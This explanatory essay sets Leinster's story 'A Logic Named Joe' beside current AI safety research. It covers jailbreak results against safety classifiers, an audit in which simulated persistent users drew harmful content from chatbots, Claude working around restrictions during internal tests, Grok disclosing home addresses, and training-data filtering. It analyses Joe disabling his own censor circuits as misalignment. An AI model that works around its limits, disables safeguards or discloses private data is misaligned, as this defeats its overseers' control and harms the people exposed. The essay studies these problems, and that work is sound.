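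Suppose people ask a model 1,000,000 questions, 1,000 of them harmful. A filter that catches 95 per cent of the harmful questions and wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of the rest will stop 950 harmful questions and let 50 through. It will also refuse 4,995 harmless questions, so about five out of six refusals will be mistakes. Joe thinks the censor circuits hamper good service. He would have a point about a filter like this, although Leinster never shows the circuits blocking a harmless question.

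*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reduced the problem considerably. It checks each answer together with the question that prompted it, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a slower, more accurate filter. It refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. At that rate, the filter in the example would turn away about 500 harmless questions. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got all eight target questions answered as fully as an unguarded model would.

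That result depends on who attacked the system and how long they had. When the same researchers went back to the 2025 design, they found four jailbreaks that got answers to every target question with at least half the usual detail, which nobody had managed in the original contest. Experts outside the paid programme also broke an intermediate version of the new system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

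Evading a filter can also make the answers worse, whereas Joe's customers get the logics service's best work. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74 per cent on a set of very hard science questions, but only 32 and 49 per cent when the researchers applied two techniques for evading the older filters.

Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon of this kind takes many steps, and a non-expert needs good help with nearly all of them. In their simplified model, an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten is 0.6 to the power of ten, or about 0.6 per cent. This low probability is less reassuring about the crimes in the story, because most of them need only one answer.

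Protection varies widely among the products people use. For *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI in May and June 2026 against six kinds of harm named in a Canadian online safety bill, including incitement to violence and the encouragement of self-harm in children. A language model played a determined user in 420 long conversations, in English and French. A second model, from a company outside the audit, graded the answers, and human editors reviewed the graded conversations. In 145 conversations, about one in three, the product eventually generated the harmful content in full.

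The version of Claude that outside developers use failed in 2 per cent of conversations, Meta AI's app in 5 per cent, ChatGPT's app in 38 per cent and Gemini's public app in 67 per cent. The researchers disclosed that they had used Claude to help with coding and drafting. The simulated users were persistent and knew something about overcoming a model's refusals, so the figures don't show how often a person who simply asks, as Leinster's characters do, would get a harmful answer.

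The audit also helps answer whether Joe's disaster comes from a broken censor or a machine without judgement. Steel and colleagues attribute Claude's protection to the trained model, and Meta AI's to a filter that stops the exchange before the model can answer. Either approach can work well, but Leinster's network has only the filter. His censors do seem to consider who is asking, though, while none of the four chatbots checked a user's age.

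### Joe's motive

Joe blocks the censor circuits while the family is out for a drive and nobody has asked him for anything harmful, so his bypass is closer to misalignment than to misuse. The misuse begins only when people take up his offer.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder behaviour of this kind, in which Claude mostly worked around restrictions instead of stopping, with minimal effect on the outside world. Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Claude got round limits on its own actions, but Joe goes further by removing limits on what everyone else can ask.

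Joe means well and has no secret plan, but could still be misaligned. In its assessment of some earlier and more serious cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic called Claude's actions misaligned even though the models had only tried to solve their assigned exercises and it found no attempt to conceal evidence.

Joe's eagerness to be useful also has a commercial counterpart. Steel and colleagues argue that competition corrects a chatbot that refuses too much, because its users leave for another. A company rarely loses customers over the harm done by a chatbot that refuses too little, so it faces no comparable pressure to fix that. Competition could therefore lead a company to weaken its own safeguards for much the same reason as Joe, without any machine acting on its own.

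### Danger assembled from harmless facts

Leinster's technicians try to make the logics ignorant by cutting off data plates. Developers of language models can try something similar, preferably before training. A trained model has no separate store of knowledge about explosives to disconnect, because what it has learned is spread through its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its responses.

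O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology related to biological weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on either the full collection of text or a filtered one. A keyword search flagged documents containing at least two suspicious terms. The strictest filter removed all of these, about 8 per cent of the main collection. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the innocent ones. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training.

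The filtered models scored no better than chance on one form of the test of the unwanted biology, and filtering did not reduce their other abilities. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material with about 300 million words and word fragments of relevant scientific text. The models were still resistant after 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards added after the main training usually fail within a few hundred.

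The strict filter can remove innocent documents that contain two suspicious words, the same drawback as the technicians' work on murder. It also didn't stop models from answering well when the question came with a passage containing the answer, as it might if the model could search the web. A second safeguard reduced this weakness, but no combination of safeguards withstood both retraining and supplied passages.

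Like a logic, a model with a search tool looks up facts when it needs them, so its safety depends partly on what it can search. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep sensitive facts in a separate database and open it only to trusted users. Leinster's network restricts access to at least one film in a similar way.

The experiment was small. Its models were weaker than others of their size, and the tests used multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology as a stand-in for dangerous biology. The researchers don't consider 10,000 steps a large amount of retraining. They think an attacker would find it harder to gather good material, since even the far less dangerous test collection they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

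The study also leaves open the story's hardest case, in which the logics work out an undiscovered poison from known facts. O'Brien and colleagues measured whether a model knew particular facts, but not whether it could work out something dangerous from the facts that remained after filtering. Filtering will presumably protect less as models get better at that kind of reasoning, and removing every fact that might contribute would leave a model of little use.

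### Private information

The "secretarial service" is the episode in the story with the closest present-day counterpart. In December 2025 the technology site Futurism tested Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, with the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Harrison Dupré reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* that requests as simple as a name and the word "address" produced ten correct current home addresses. Seven more answers gave former addresses, and another four included accurate work addresses. Grok flatly refused only one request, and it often added phone numbers, email addresses and the names and addresses of relatives without being asked.

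Ducky's wife has the same experience when she types in her neighbours' names and, without using any trick, learns more than she asked. Laurine's case is a less exact match. She reaches Ducky only because he answers a question himself, whereas a person whose address is already in an online database can't protect himself by staying quiet.

Grok also seems to have lacked a safeguard against disclosing personal information, whereas Joe disables a safeguard that exists. According to Harrison Dupré, xAI's published description of the model mentions filters for harmful requests but doesn't list requests for personal information among them. The company's terms of service prohibit users from violating a person's privacy, but that doesn't stop the chatbot from answering. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined comparably simple requests, which suggests xAI could have prevented the disclosures.

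This was one small test of the free web version. It doesn't show how the other three chatbots would have responded to a persistent user. The OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025) records the disclosures as an AI incident, but it only summarises published findings.

Many of the details were probably already available from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal records. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, urged chatbot companies to stop fuelling data brokers' contribution to doxxing, the exposure of someone's private details. A patient stalker could search the same databases by hand, but they are crowded and confusing. Grok did the searching and cross-checking in one step, much as a logic did for the young counterfeiter.

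Leinster's machines identify the right person, but in about a dozen cases Grok gave details of someone other than the person named, often in a list of people with similar names.

### The off switch

Ducky solves the problem by disconnecting one machine. A developer can do something similar with a model that runs only on its own computers, by withdrawing it or adding a filter for all users at once. Developers of open-weight models lose this option when they publish the weights for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, warns that nobody can then withdraw all the existing copies.

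Anyone with a copy of a model can run it without the filters a company would put around it, and can also retrain it. Retraining may remove safeguards by accident, without a user attempting a jailbreak or the model disabling them itself. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on ordinary encyclopedia text, a safeguard added after the main training quickly stopped working, although the text had nothing to do with biology.

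Ducky can contain Joe's flaw by keeping one machine in his cellar, but that would not work for a model file that thousands of people had already copied. O'Brien and colleagues estimated in 2025 that open-weight models were six to twelve months behind closed ones, so an ability that one company restricts may be available without those restrictions within about a year.

This makes filtering the training data attractive. If a model never learned the dangerous facts, every copy of it lacks them, at least until somebody supplies them.
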